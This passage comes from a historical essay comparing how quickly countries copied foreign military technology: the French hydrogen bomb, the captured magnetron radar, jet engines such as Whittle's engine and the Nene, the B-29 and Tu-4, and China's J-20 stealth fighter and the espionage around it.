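Carayol described his idea in a very short note, which he didn't classify. The head of his branch told Billaud that the idea had to work, then went on with his own designs. Billaud, who had lost his post as director of the laboratory the year before, found the idea strange and didn't support it either. The new director had little background in nuclear physics. France therefore had the answer for five months without its leaders knowing.

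At a meeting on 4 and 5 September 1967, the head of weapons research scheduled three tests for the following summer, two of the branch head's designs and one of Carayol's.

Meanwhile Sir William Cook, who had directed Britain's hydrogen bomb research in the 1950s, had been approaching the French military attaché in London at embassy parties and told him that France should look for something simpler. On 19 September the attaché took more information from Cook to Paris. It was brief and technical, with no design outline or precise calculations. One of the four officials who heard it immediately recognised that Carayol's design was right, and two days later the management redirected the whole test programme towards it.

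Billaud and Journé think Cook almost certainly acted with his government's approval. Britain wanted to join the Common Market, and de Gaulle was keeping it out. The French kept the episode so secret that even within their atomic energy commission it did not become widely known until 1996.

Billaud estimates that the hint saved one or two months. Carayol's design was already on the test schedule, and Billaud thinks early calculations would have shown that the other two were inefficient. He supposes that without Cook, the team would have tested the principle in a smaller device before testing a full-sized one.

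Billaud's estimate of the time the hint saved is probably near the low end of the plausible range. It assumes that the laboratory, which had already failed to recognise the right idea for five months, would have recognised it within another month or two. France also tested in campaigns, so a short delay could have become a much longer one if the device had missed the summer of 1968, and de Gaulle's deadline would have passed.

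Billaud also had a stake in the story, as one of the three scientists whom a French minister named in 1968 as mainly responsible for the success. The publisher of Robert Dautray's *Memoirs* (2007) presents Dautray, a physicist whom the government brought in during 1967, as the only major French scientist to answer de Gaulle's appeal. Billaud says that Dautray contributed almost nothing to the discovery. A larger role for Cook would leave less credit for all of these scientists.

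Even so, France can't have owed him the idea, because Carayol wrote his note in April and the detailed information arrived in September. The managers learned from that information which of their own designs to back. Billaud says that without Carayol's sketch they would have struggled to understand the message and might have suspected a trick. Even with the sketch, they planned a third device in case the British had misled them.

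Fuchs's scheme gave the Soviets far more detail than Cook gave the French, but they received it before anyone had built a working hydrogen bomb, and they set it aside. When Cook made his few remarks, his country already had a hydrogen bomb, and the French team was already considering the right idea. The same remarks might have helped a team much more if it had worked on the problem for years without finding the idea, provided it believed him.

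## Radar, jet engines and bombers: copying with the machine in hand

In the 1940s, several governments got hold of another country's machine and copied it, whereas the countries that followed the United States to the hydrogen bomb had no American one to take apart. Germany recovered a British radar set from a crashed bomber. The Soviet Union bought British jet engines and kept American bombers that had landed on its territory, and Britain gave the United States a jet engine. Because we know roughly when each machine arrived, we can separate the time the copiers spent without it from the time they spent copying it.

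### Inventing the same thing twice

Two countries can develop the same technology at about the same time without copying. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany each had a jet engine running on a test bench in 1937, and neither had the other's engine to work from. A German jet aircraft flew in August 1939 and a British one in May 1941. Someone who knew only the flight dates might think Britain had copied Germany in under two years.

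Radar has a similar history. Brow traces it to Heinrich Hertz, who found in the 1880s that solid objects reflect radio waves, and to Christian Hülsmeyer, who used the effect in 1904 to detect a barge on the Rhine. Governments took little interest until after the First World War. British work on aircraft detection began in 1935, after researchers trying to show that radio waves wouldn't work as a "death ray" noticed that aircraft disturbed the waves. By 1938 Germany had a radar called Freya that could detect aircraft 40 to 75 km away. Neither programme copied the other, but both could use Hertz's physics and Hülsmeyer's idea, and both countries had the industry to develop them. It is therefore much less surprising that they developed radar at about the same time than it would be if each had started from nothing.

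### Judging British radar by German radar

Germany had good radar, yet it misjudged what the British were doing with theirs. The British stations, called Chain Home, were visible to German reconnaissance aircraft and used a wavelength of about 12 metres. Brow gives two accounts of how the Germans missed their purpose, which don't quite agree. In one, a Zeppelin flew to Britain in summer 1939 to listen for radar, but its receivers covered only short wavelengths like those of German sets. In the other, German listeners did pick up the 12-metre signals, but General Wolfgang Martini could not believe that anyone would use them for radar, because German sets had long used much shorter waves. In both accounts, the Germans wrongly assumed that British radar would resemble theirs. In July 1940, the head of German air force intelligence left the radar network out of his survey of British air power.

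The British made a similar mistake. In 1939 a sympathetic German scientist sent them, through their naval attaché in Oslo, a letter describing several German projects, including radar. The service ministries dismissed it as disinformation. Scientists who believed it were not taken seriously until 1941, when the British intercepted signals connected with particular German radars.

Even a captured Chain Home transmitter would not have shown the Germans how Air Chief Marshal Hugh Dowding's command used radar reports to direct its fighters. Dowding could send aircraft up when an attack was coming instead of keeping patrols in the air all day. German radars also warned fighter units of approaching aircraft, but each unit relied on its own radar and nobody directed them centrally.

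Germany could have afforded a similar system, since all the radar Britain had installed by the end of 1940 cost about as much as one battleship. Brow thinks Germany lacked a clear purpose for its radar because Hitler's planners expected quick offensives and had little interest in defensive equipment. The British, who remembered the bombing of London in the First World War, knew exactly what they wanted radar to do.

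Brow's figure of nine months for the British lead is a rough judgement. He takes it as the length of the Battle of Britain, though British historians usually date the battle from July to October 1940. An advantage in organisation is also harder to date than a machine, because a rival's version doesn't start working on a single day.

### A magnetron in the wreckage

A radar with a short wavelength can produce a narrow beam from an antenna small enough to fit in an aircraft. Early sets could not do this well because no available source could produce waves a few centimetres long with enough power. The cavity magnetron, a vacuum tube with carefully shaped hollows in a metal block, provided that power.

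Two physicists at the University of Birmingham had invented the cavity magnetron by late February 1940, according to *Tizard Mission's War-Winning Gift*, a popular account, and an experimental radar was using one by May. The first one produced about 400 watts. Engineers at Britain's General Electric Company, a separate firm from the American General Electric, raised this to more than 100,000 watts by 1941. Slides from the University of Edinburgh (2024) report that in September 1940 a test radar on the English coast detected a surfaced submarine 11 km away.

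The British knew that an aircraft carrying a magnetron might crash in enemy territory. For a time Churchill would not allow magnetrons to be flown over continental Europe, according to *LMS 10*, a museum page on the German copy. In late 1941 the British ordered 50 radar sets that used a klystron, another kind of microwave tube, to mislead the Germans about what Britain had. In June 1942 a bomber crash killed the engineers who were comparing the klystron and magnetron sets.

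Early in 1943 a British bomber crashed near Rotterdam carrying H2S, a magnetron radar that showed the crew a map of the ground below. *The German Wartime Struggle to catch up with Allied Power Magnetron Technology* (Bauer, 2009) describes the German response using the minutes of the committee that ran it.

| Date | German progress |
|---|---|
| 22 February 1943 | The committee first meets, and soon plans six copies of the set |
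| 17 March | Engineers have parts of a second set, and compare a German magnetron with a British one |
| 8 April | Most circuit diagrams and all the mechanical drawings are ready |
| 19 May | Telefunken, the main contractor, has delivered four copied magnetrons |
| 1 June | The committee sees the first copied set, with some wiring still to do |
| 25 February 1944 | At least nine test sets exist of Berlin A, a German redesign |
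| 1 July 1944 | Industry has delivered about 35 Berlin A sets |

The first copied magnetrons appeared about three years and three months after the British invention, but less than three months after the committee first met. From the wreck, the Germans learned all at once that the magnetron existed and which technical approach worked, and they had a specimen to copy. The wreck contained no drawings, so they made their own. They also questioned captured airmen, who confirmed that the set was mainly for navigation. One German officer suggested taking a helpful prisoner on a test flight to ask him how the copy compared with the original.

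Secrecy does not fully explain the three years before the crash. Germans had already worked on magnetrons, but Brow, citing a history of radar, says the military authorities' lack of interest limited the work. As with stealth, it is hard to tell how much of the delay came from the pioneer's security and how much from the rival's priorities.

The crashed radar set was also incomplete. Its display unit was too badly damaged to copy, so the Germans had to redesign part of it. They struggled to make reliable detector diodes, which turn the returning signal into one the set can use. They were also short of good magnets, so some of the copies used British magnets from wrecks and the others used electromagnets. The first working set consisted mostly of original British modules.

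The Germans learned other things only by building the tubes. Karl Steimel, who led Telefunken's work on the magnetron, found that mounting the cathode, the part that emits electrons, at a slight tilt spread the output over a wider band of frequencies. In 1944 the Germans recovered a newer British radar set almost undamaged near Wiesbaden. It had a longer range and gave clearer pictures than their copies, but they didn't know why. One member of the committee proposed swapping its modules one at a time to find out which made the difference.

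The harder problem was making enough magnetrons. In June 1943 the two producers together made five or six a week. One of them, Sanitas, was making ten a week by July, but its magnetron works was destroyed in September, and Telefunken could then supply only five a month. Bauer argues that the Germans understood the technology well enough, and that bombing and a shortage of engineers held them back. The minutes support him on the later shortage of magnetrons. But output was already tiny in June, before Sanitas lost its works, so a stretched industry must have been part of the problem from the start.

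The Berlin A redesign was half the size of H2S and 60% lighter. Bauer estimates from serial numbers and other evidence that Germany built about 500 Berlin sets, of which perhaps 100 were operational when the war ended. He estimates that at least 2,000 Naxos receivers were also used. These simpler devices picked up transmissions from British radar and showed where they came from. In October 1943 the committee heard that one on a tower had found the direction of bombers 180 to 200 km away. The wreck therefore helped the Germans counter British radar on a much larger scale than it helped them copy it.

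### Whittle's engine in America

In October 1941 Britain sent one of Whittle's engines to the American company General Electric, with drawings of a later version and a few British engineers. General Electric had its own version running in April 1942, and two of its engines powered an American jet aircraft that October.

Whittle's first engine ran five years before General Electric's, but the American company needed only about six months once it had the British material. It got almost every kind of help at once, from people who wanted it to succeed. It also had long experience with turbosuperchargers, in which hot exhaust gas spins a turbine, so it knew something about making metal parts that could survive the heat. Cohen and Levinthal expect a good copier to have this sort of prior knowledge. The American engineers still had to adapt the design and make it reliable, and their first jet aircraft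 was too slow to be much use in combat.

The engine, the drawings and the engineers arrived together, so this case can't show how much each one helped. It is useful mainly as a comparison with the Soviet Union, which got British engines a few years later on much less friendly terms.

### The Nene and the MiG-15

The Soviet Union did little useful work on jet engines during the war, according to SpeedReaders' review of the book *Early Soviet Jet Fighters*. In 1945 it captured German engines and began to copy them. The German engines were advanced but wore out quickly, partly because Germany had been short of the right metals. Replacing a German alloy with a Soviet one shortened one engine's life further, according to the website Aviation of World War II.

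Rolls-Royce first ran the Nene, one of the most powerful jet engines of its time, in October 1944. In spring 1946 Moscow placed an unexpected order for Nenes and the smaller Derwent. The British Air Ministry, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *The Comet Affair*, said Rolls-Royce was confident it could stay "several steps ahead" of any customer. The Nene was no longer on the secret list, and a minister later told Parliament that refusing a licence would have gone against the export policy of the time (Hansard, 1948).

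The Soviets also asked for the right to manufacture the engines. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Jet that Shocked the West* reports that the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, offered a production licence on condition that the engines were used only for non-military purposes. But Austin Low, a government minister, said in a 1953 debate (Hansard) that Britain had classified the manufacturing rights as secret and refused to sell them. Low is more believable on this point, because he was a Conservative attacking Attlee's Labour government and had no reason to falsely credit it with a sensible decision.

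Britain withheld the export licence for several months on security grounds, then gave way under Soviet pressure. It allowed the sale of 10 Nenes in September 1946 and 15 more in March 1947, as the supply minister told Parliament in 1948. Rolls-Royce also sold 30 Derwents. According to another answer in Hansard (1948), all 55 engines had been delivered by January 1948.

The fullest account of the copying is *Turbojet engines RD-500, RD-45* by Placha Hetman (2020), an aviation enthusiast who gives no sources, so its details need some caution. He writes that a Soviet delegation toured Rolls-Royce and six other British firms in December 1946. It included MiG fighter co-designer Artem Mikoyan, engine designer Vladimir Klimov and a metallurgist. Klimov stayed until February. On 15 February 1947 the Soviet government secretly decided to copy both engines, and the first Derwents left England in March.

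Placha Hetman also says that Soviet intelligence had obtained engine documents, but Low insisted that the Soviets had learned what they needed from the Nenes themselves. We therefore can't be sure that the Soviets worked from the engines alone, though they had no official drawings and no British advisers in their factories.

The copied Derwent first ran on 31 December 1947, about nine months after the first engines left England, but it was not yet usable. Its turbine blades were the worst problem. The British made theirs from Nimonic 80, a nickel-chromium alloy that resists creep, the slow stretching of hot metal under load. The Soviet substitute withstood the heat but crept, so the blades lengthened in use and damaged the turbine. Engineers can learn what a blade is made of from a specimen, but not how to make the alloy or cast it reliably. The Soviet factory rejected more than 30% of its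 blade castings.

The Soviets caused some of the other faults themselves. Klimov's engineers simplified the fuel system, which made the fuel burn unevenly, and replaced the ten combustion chambers with nine larger ones, which cracked. The engine passed a 100-hour test in September 1948. It was slightly heavier than the original and had about 11% less thrust. The first copies took as much as 20,000 hours of labour each, but by March 1949 the factory had cut this to 4,700.

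The Nene copy had similar troubles at first, but Mikoyan could keep designing the MiG-15 fighter because he had imported engines for the prototypes. The first prototype flew on 30 December 1947. By October 1949, according to Low, the aircraft was in service and Soviet factories were producing an almost exact copy of the Nene in quantity. That was five years after the Nene first ran and less than three years after the earliest deliveries. In 1951 MiG-15s were fighting British and allied forces in Korea.

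The MAPS Air Museum's *Kilmov VK 1F* (2024) repeats a story that a Rolls-Royce executive discovered the copying in Beijing in 1958. But a member had already told Parliament in March 1951 that the engines of the MiGs in Korea were simply copies of the Nene (Hansard, 1951).

### Did the sale save the Soviets two years?

Low told Parliament that Britain had led the Soviet Union in jet engines by about five years in 1946, and that the sale had cut this lead by about two years. On his figures, the Soviets would have matched Britain's 1946 engines in 1951 without the sale, but they did so in 1949. He gave no basis for the five-year estimate, and he had a political interest in making the sale look damaging.

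George Wigg, the Labour member who opposed him, had the opposite interest. He said engineers had told him the real secret was the know-how, which the Soviets could not get even by buying the engine. This was partly right, as the trouble with the turbine blades shows. But the Soviets did not need British know-how if they could develop their own within two or three years, with a working engine to compare against.

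Wigg also suggested that without British engines the Soviets might have developed German designs further, with unknown results. In one version of this argument, buying the Nene might have drawn Soviet designers away from a type of compressor with more potential. The Nene had a centrifugal compressor, which flings air outwards from a spinning wheel. The Germans had used axial compressors, which push air straight back through rows of blades and later became standard in large jet engines.

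Low said he found no justification for this argument. However, according to a formerly secret intelligence note at History Commons, Alexander Mikulin, a leading Soviet designer, built and tested an axial engine with 6,000 pounds of thrust in 1946–47. It suffered many failures, and the intelligence officers thought he dropped it when the Nene became available. The Nene produced about 5,000 pounds, so Mikulin's engine would have been more powerful if he had made it reliable. He then seems to have moved on to an engine of 10,000 pounds. The Nene may have diverted him from one axial engine, but it also gave the air force an engine to use while he worked on a better one.

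Mikulin's failures are the closest thing to a test of how much the specimen helped, because he worked in the same industry at the same time as Klimov. Arkhip Lyulka's TR-1, another Soviet engine of the period, was also unsuccessful. Ingenium's *Hold on to your shovel, it's time to clear the snow!*, from Canada's national science museums, says that no Soviet design could compare with the Nene. This makes Low's figure of two years plausible, although these failures don't show when another Soviet design would have worked.

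Neither theory about latecomers fully explains how the Soviets copied the Nene. They had little experience with jets before 1945 but still copied a state-of-the-art engine, as Gerschenkron's argument would suggest. However, they had first practised on German engines for about two years, and their lack of the necessary metallurgy caused much of their trouble, as Cohen and Levinthal would expect.

Klimov's team then enlarged the Nene to make the VK-1, which had about a fifth more thrust and powered later MiG-15s. By then Britain had developed engines of other designs, so the Soviets had matched one engine, but not necessarily the industry that made it. The West's lead in later jet engines lasted much longer.

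### Bombers that landed in Siberia

In 1944 three American B-29 bombers made emergency landings near Vladivostok during operations against Japan. The Soviet Union was not then at war with Japan, so it interned the crews and kept the aircraft. In 1945 Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to copy them. Tupolev's engineers took one apart to measure its parts and kept another intact for reference.

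The Tu-4, the Soviet copy of the B-29, first flew in May 1947, four years and eight months after the original. That was nearly three years after the first B-29 landed in Soviet territory, but only about two years after Stalin ordered the copy.

The Soviets had complete B-29s whose most important parts had no crash damage, but no American drawings or advisers. They could see the shape of every part and how the parts fitted together. However, the Americans had specified the thickness of the aluminium skin in fractions of an inch, and Soviet mills rolled sheet in metric sizes. Rounding every sheet up would make the aircraft too heavy, and rounding down might make parts of it too weak. The engineers had to recalculate much of the structure and get the mills to produce new sizes. They avoided copying the B-29's engine by using a Soviet one from a family descended from American designs. Many suppliers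 had to learn to make instruments, electrical equipment and materials that were new to Soviet industry.

Stalin's order to copy the aircraft closely may have saved time by ending arguments over which parts to change. Klimov's engineers made their own changes to the Derwent, and two of these caused faults that they then had to fix. But factories that use different materials can't copy everything exactly, so their engineers still have to know which differences matter.

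### How much faster with a specimen?

| Technology | First worked | Specimen arrived | First working copy | Copying lag | Time with the specimen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetron | February 1940 | Early 1943 | May 1943 | 3 years 3 months | About 3 months |
| Whittle's engine | April 1937 | October 1941 | April 1942 | 5 years | About 6 months |
| Nene | October 1944 | 1946–47 | By October 1949 | At most 5 years | Under 3 years |
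| B-29 | September 1942 | July 1944 | May 1947 | 4 years 8 months | Nearly 3 years |

The copying lags of three to five years look similar to the Soviet lag of four years on the atomic bomb, when the Soviets had drawings from spies but no bomb to examine. Having a specimen seems to make little difference to the lag because it usually arrives late. Whittle's engine had existed for more than four years before the Americans got one, and the magnetron had existed for three years before the Germans recovered one from a British bomber.

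The last column better measures the effect of having a specimen, but its figures end at different stages of work. The magnetron's three months ended with four tubes, while the Nene's three years ended with production in quantity. Counting only to the first run, as for the magnetron, gives about nine months for the Soviet copy of the Derwent. For the magnetron, 35 redesigned radar sets were delivered about 16 months after the crash, and those were still for trials.

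Without a specimen to copy, France took two years and seven months to test a hydrogen bomb after de Gaulle gave the order, and the Soviet Union took four years to test an atomic bomb after making it the top priority. The Soviet bomb took longer than any of the copies in the table, but the French one took slightly less time than the Tu-4. Building a bomber and building a hydrogen bomb are such different problems that these comparisons can't show how much time a specimen saves.

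Four transfers are too few for an average to mean much. Two went to the same country, and in a third the pioneer was helping the copier. In every case the copier already had a large industry and an urgent military need. All four attempts also succeeded, and historians have less reason to write about captured machines that engineers failed to understand.

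## Stealth aircraft and modern jet engines: slow copying despite espionage

In the 1940s, those who had a foreign machine to copy got their own version working within about three years. China had more kinds of help with stealth aircraft: wreckage of an American one, many stolen files and, for a missile, an engineer it paid who had worked on an American stealth bomber. It still took nearly twenty years to put a stealth fighter into service. By then it had also spent decades trying to match foreign jet engines that it could take apart.

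### A Soviet theory and an American aircraft

When a radar wave hits a tilted flat panel, most of it bounces away from the radar, as light would from a tilted mirror, but the panel's edges scatter some of it back. To predict how visible an aircraft will be to radar, engineers must calculate this scattering. The Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev published a method for doing so in the 1960s. American intelligence translated his work in 1971, and Brow reports that it played a central part in Lockheed's bid to build a stealth prototype.

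In 1974 Lockheed's engineers began designing an aircraft made of flat panels, whose radar reflections a computer could calculate. Stealth wasn't very secret at first, because nobody knew whether it would matter. The Pentagon's research agency had offered small unclassified contracts to several companies, and Lockheed's advanced design group almost missed out because the offer went to the wrong division. The government began to hide the programme's existence only after Lockheed won the prototype contract in April 1976. The prototype, Have Blue, first flew in December 1977.

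The flat panels that made the aircraft hard to detect also made it hard to fly. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, recount that Clarence "Kelly" Johnson, Lockheed's most famous designer, thought the shape would never fly. It flew only because software constantly corrected the aircraft's movements, and that software drew on more than twenty years of work on computer-assisted flight. Any Soviet designer could have read Ufimtsev, but would also have needed similar software to make such an aircraft fly.

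Lockheed developed Have Blue into the F-117, which secretly entered service in 1983. The US government revealed it in November 1988 and first used it in combat in Panama the next year. In the 1991 Gulf War, F-117s flew about 2% of the attack missions and hit nearly 40% of the strategic targets. Serbian forces shot one down with a missile in March 1999. American planners had sent F-117s along the same routes for days, which helped the Serbian forces target it.

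China began work on a stealth fighter, the J-20, in the late 1990s according to Gilli and Gilli, or the early 2000s according to Brow. Gilli and Gilli date its first test to 2010, but the first flight is usually dated to January 2011. Odisha TV's *Ind American sentenced to 32 yrs of imprisonment* places a flight test in the weeks before 24 January 2011. The J-20 entered service in autumn 2017. Russia began its stealth fighter, the Su-57, in 2002. It first flew in January 2010, and the air force received the first production aircraft in December 2020.

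| The clock starts when | Years to J-20's first flight | Years to J-20 in service | Years to Su-57's first flight | Years to Su-57 in service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have Blue flies (December 1977) | 33 | 40 | 32 | 43 |
| The US reveals the F-117 (November 1988) | 22 | 29 | 21 | 32 |
| The Gulf War begins (January 1991) | 20 | 27 | 19 | 30 |
| The rival starts its own project (late 1990s; 2002) | About 13 | About 19 | About 8 | About 18 |

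If a flying prototype counts as a working equivalent, the copying lag is 33 years for China and 32 for Russia. These are by far the longest lags among the weapons considered so far. But China had no stealth fighter project for about 20 of its 33 years, and Russia had none for about 24 of its 32.

The F-22, the American fighter that the J-20 most resembles, took about twenty years from the start of the project to service in 2005, and China took about as long to develop the J-20. Despite everything it stole, China was no faster than the pioneer, which counts against Gerschenkron's latecomer advantage. But China started from much further behind, having built only combat aircraft based on Soviet designs of the 1950s and 1960s, while the United States had already designed the F-117. That China still took about the same time may be a sign that what it stole helped.

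### What China got from spying

Gilli and Gilli report that Chinese hackers broke into Pentagon servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011 and accessed about fifty terabytes of data, including designs of American stealth fighters. Court cases provide more detail about two other operations.

Su Bin, a Chinese businessman in the aerospace trade, admitted working with two people in China from October 2008 to March 2014 to steal data from American companies, including Boeing, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Conspired to Hack into U.S. Defense Contractors’ Systems Sentenced*. Prosecutors described his partners as military officers. One of them would break into a network and email Su a list of its files. Su chose which to take and translated some into Chinese. He and his partners also wrote reports to Chinese military intelligence on the material's value. They claimed to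 have taken 630,000 files on the C-17 transport aircraft, about 65 gigabytes, as well as data on the F-22, according to The Register (2016).

Su's job shows that theft on this scale needs people who understand the subject, because a hacker can't tell from a long list of file names which ones matter. What China built with the files is much less clear. Prosecutors had to prove only that Su stole them, not that anyone used them, and Su had a reason to exaggerate their value because he hoped to sell them. The dates also limit what he can have contributed to the J-20, which flew less than two and a half years after his operation began. Its designers must have settled its basic shape by then, though the stolen data could still have helped them improve it.

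Noshir Gowadia gave China his skill as well as documents. He worked at the aircraft maker Northrop from about 1968 to 1986, where he helped develop the engine installation and stealth features of the B-2 bomber. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Hawaii Man Sentenced to 32 Years in Prison for Providing Defense Information* describes six trips he made to China between July 2003 and June 2005. He designed an exhaust nozzle to make a cruise missile harder for heat-seeking weapons to detect, helped test it and analysed the results. China paid him at least $110,000.

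The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Former B-2 engineer gets 32 years for selling secrets to China* (2011) reports that Gowadia's lawyers argued he had given China only unclassified information. The jury disagreed and convicted him over a presentation about the nozzle and a computer file that predicted how visible the missile would be. Even if his lawyers had been right, he could have saved the Chinese team a lot of time, because someone who has designed such nozzles knows which ideas are worth trying. His case is the best evidence that espionage contributed to a particular Chinese stealth design. But that design was only one part of a missile, and the prosecutors didn't show that China ever put the missile into service. One American official said the full damage "may never be known".

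China also obtained wreckage of the F-117 that fell in Serbia. Chinese engineers could study the coatings and how the panels fitted together, but the aircraft used stealth methods from the 1970s. American designers had since learned to calculate radar reflections from curved surfaces, and neither the B-2 nor the F-22 has the F-117's faceted shape.

James Lewis, an American technology analyst, gave foreign help more credit for China's progress. His 2014 testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*, attributes the improvement in Chinese weapons mainly to better manufacturing and to foreign technology, some bought and some stolen. He thought that, outside a few areas such as missiles, China still couldn't do enough of its own applied research to build modern weapons. This is compatible with slow copying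 of stealth, because Lewis was explaining why Chinese weapons had improved over earlier Chinese ones, and they could improve a great deal while staying behind American ones.

### Why complex machines might resist theft

Gilli and Gilli argue that weapons have become harder to copy because they have become more complex. A combat aircraft had hundreds of parts in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 used about 1,000 lines of software, the F-22 1.7 million and the later F-35 5.6 million.

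Parts can interfere with one another, and the number of possible conflicts grows faster than the number of parts. Because *n* parts form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, an aircraft with 300 parts has about 45,000 pairs and one with 300,000 parts has about 45 billion, a millionfold increase, though most of those parts never affect each other. The growth is quadratic, although Gilli and Gilli call it exponential.

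In their view, a copier gains an advantage over the pioneer only if it can fairly easily acquire the factories and skills that the copy requires, and if the pioneer's know-how spreads before the weapon becomes obsolete. They think both conditions held before the First World War and that neither does now.

They extend Cohen and Levinthal's idea of absorptive capacity to factories and skills. In both world wars, car makers could switch to aircraft and tanks because the machine tools and methods were much the same, but makers of stealth aircraft need precision that hardly any civilian firm needs. Three screws that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can spoil an aircraft's stealth. A spy ring told the Soviet Union how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines weren't accurate enough to make them. In the early 1980s the Soviets bought suitable machines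 from a subsidiary of the Japanese company Toshiba, in breach of Western export controls, but a workforce's experience is harder to acquire this way.

Copying an aircraft also takes experience, which is now spread across many more engineers. About fifty engineers designed the F-117, but more than 6,000 worked on the F-35, and each of them knows only a small part of it. A single defector can therefore reveal much less of the whole design than before. Gowadia, for example, knew about stealthy exhausts, and China paid him to work on one.

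Countries can even lose the ability to make technology they pioneered. The United States spent ten years and more than $90 million relearning how to make Fogbank, a material in its own nuclear warheads, because it had kept few records and almost all the experts had left. MacKenzie and Spinardi expect the same to happen to bomb design on a larger scale. Gilli and Gilli's other example, the F-22, is weaker evidence of lost knowledge. Six years after the last F-22 was built, the US Air Force estimated that restarting production would cost $10 billion, but a restart would require new tooling and suppliers even if no knowledge had been lost.

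Gilli and Gilli also cite China's small cost savings, which they put at only 14–20% by comparing estimates of $100–120 million for a J-20 with $143 million for an F-22. On those figures, the saving would be 16–30%. In any case, the price of one aircraft mostly reflects the cost of making it, whereas a copier would expect to save mainly on research.

Japan may be a more telling case, because it had American help and didn't need to steal. In the 1980s and 1990s it was a leader in high technology and had worked with the United States on weapons for decades. Yet its F-2 fighter, based on the American F-16, was no better than the F-16C and cost at least twice as much to produce.

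### Germany and the Dreadnought

To test their theory, Gilli and Gilli compare the J-20 with an earlier case of catching up. In 1906 Britain commissioned the battleship HMS *Dreadnought*. Its steam turbines and all-big-gun main armament made every existing battleship obsolete. Gilli and Gilli judge that Germany caught up in three to five years, although it had been building warships for only a little over a decade.

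Germany did this without making good use of the information it had. Its navy had known about the all-big-gun idea since 1903, but its shipyards kept working on older designs until late 1905. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the naval programme, feared that costlier ships would break up the political coalition that paid for them, and he obstructed German research on turbines. Yet by 1910–11 German firms without a foreign partner were making turbines, some of them better than British ones. Germany's steel industry also helped, since six inches of Krupp armour stopped about as much as eight inches of British armour. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.45% of British shots hit, compared with 2.3% of German shots.

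By contrast, China had a faster-growing economy, far more foreign investment and much better spies. If those things made copying easier, China should have matched the F-22 more quickly than Germany matched the *Dreadnought*. Gilli and Gilli conclude that China still hadn't matched the F-22 by early 2019, because the J-20 was easier to detect from the side and rear, had small forward wings that reflected radar, and lacked the engines its designers wanted.

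The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) objects that the *Dreadnought* mostly recombined existing technology, and that Japan and the United States had thought of such a ship first. If so, Germany copied an arrangement of familiar parts, and its success is weak evidence of how easily it could have copied something new. According to the article, the argument holds for the most advanced weapons but probably does not apply to simpler ones that also matter in war, such as cruise missiles.

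Germany was already making excellent guns and armour in 1906, while China in the late 1990s was about two generations behind in fighters. The *Dreadnought* comparison therefore can't separate the effect of complexity from the effect of starting further behind.

The evidence about the German ships is also much better than the evidence about the J-20. Historians can count hits in a battle, but outsiders have had to judge the J-20 from photographs, anonymous sources and reports in the Chinese press. Gilli and Gilli admit that they have little information about its radar and its software for combining data. They infer that both lag behind because the J-20 reportedly had problems with its flight-control software, which is easier to write. This is a reasonable guess, but it is hardly independent support for their theory.

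### Engines that China could take apart

A lack of information is a weaker explanation for China's trouble with jet engines. Modern fighters use turbofans, in which a fan pushes some of the air around the engine's hot core instead of through it. China had access to Rolls-Royce turbofans in the 1970s. It later saw American F-16 fighters through Pakistan and got a licence from Russia to build the Su-27 fighter. Russian experts trained Chinese workers to assemble the aircraft and to make key materials, and most of the world's large engine makers set up operations in China.

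In 2004 China broke the agreement with Russia and began building its own version of the Su-27, the J-11. At one point its Chinese engines reportedly needed an overhaul every 30 flight hours, compared with every 400 for the Su-27's. Between 2010 and 2015 China spent about $22 billion developing an engine for its combat aircraft. The engine intended for the J-20 exploded in a ground test in 2015, and three years later, according to an anonymous source, engineers still hadn't found the main cause of its problems. At the Zhuhai air show in November 2018, three of the four J-20s that performed had Russian engines.

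A fighter engine has to withstand great heat and stress. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Already, but Not Yet* reports that soon after China unveiled the J-20, Andrew Erickson of the US Naval War College called the metallurgy of such engines a "bottleneck" for China. Some gaps around a turbofan's moving parts are so small that a tenth of a millimetre matters. A nearly correct design can still be useless. Gilli and Gilli point out in The Diplomat's *China’s Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that a 0.1% chance of engine failure would be unacceptable in a fighter with only one engine.

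Digital controls also made engines harder to copy. Western engines began to use fully digital control systems in the 1980s, according to *China's Development of Advanced Fighter Technology* (2021). An engineer can take apart an older engine, measure its valves and see what they do, but can't work out what a computer program does by looking at it. By 2021 Chinese researchers were doing advanced work on some components. One group had reported using laser printing to make turbine blades and the disc that holds them as a single titanium part, which saves weight.

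The Soviet engineers who copied the Nene had also struggled with turbine blades, but they had an almost exact copy in mass production within three years. China took much longer, which supports the complexity argument, but it didn't make a full effort throughout. Gilli and Gilli themselves say that China gave military aircraft less attention than missiles or warships during the Cold War, and later it could buy engines from Russia. The Soviet Union in 1946 couldn't count on a steady foreign supply and had to make its own engines.

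China has also made progress since Gilli and Gilli wrote. At the 2021 Zhuhai show it flew J-20s with Chinese engines, so the failures of 2018 don't show what its engineers can do today. By 2021 China had been able to study foreign turbofans for more than forty years. Those forty years aren't a copying lag for any one engine, because the best foreign engines kept improving and China was trying to match the newer ones.

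### Rivals that had other plans

Complexity helps to explain why the J-20 took nearly twenty years once China had begun, but it explains the two decades before that less well. Some governments may not have tried to build stealth aircraft because they thought it was too hard. The late start had at least three other reasons.

The Soviet Union preferred to improve its air defences, and a country that expects to defend its own territory has less use for aircraft designed to enter enemy airspace undetected. In 1984 American intelligence thought that any Soviet stealth programme was probably at a very early stage and unlikely to put aircraft into service before the 1990s. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger said that by 1987 the threat from American aircraft had made the Soviets spend the equivalent of over $120 billion on air defence.

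Brow thinks that the Soviets had the science and industry to build stealth aircraft. Ufimtsev's theory supports him on the science. He bases the claim about industry on an index of national power that puts the Soviet Union slightly ahead of the United States in the 1980s. But the index counts soldiers, military spending, steel, energy and population, none of which measures a country's ability to write flight-control software.

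The Soviet collapse explains much of Russia's delay but none of China's. The Gulf War had shown Soviet air force leaders what stealth could do, but the Soviet Union, which would have paid for a response, dissolved within a year. Russia's score on the same index had fallen to 0.03 by 2007, from about 0.17 for the Soviet Union in the 1980s.

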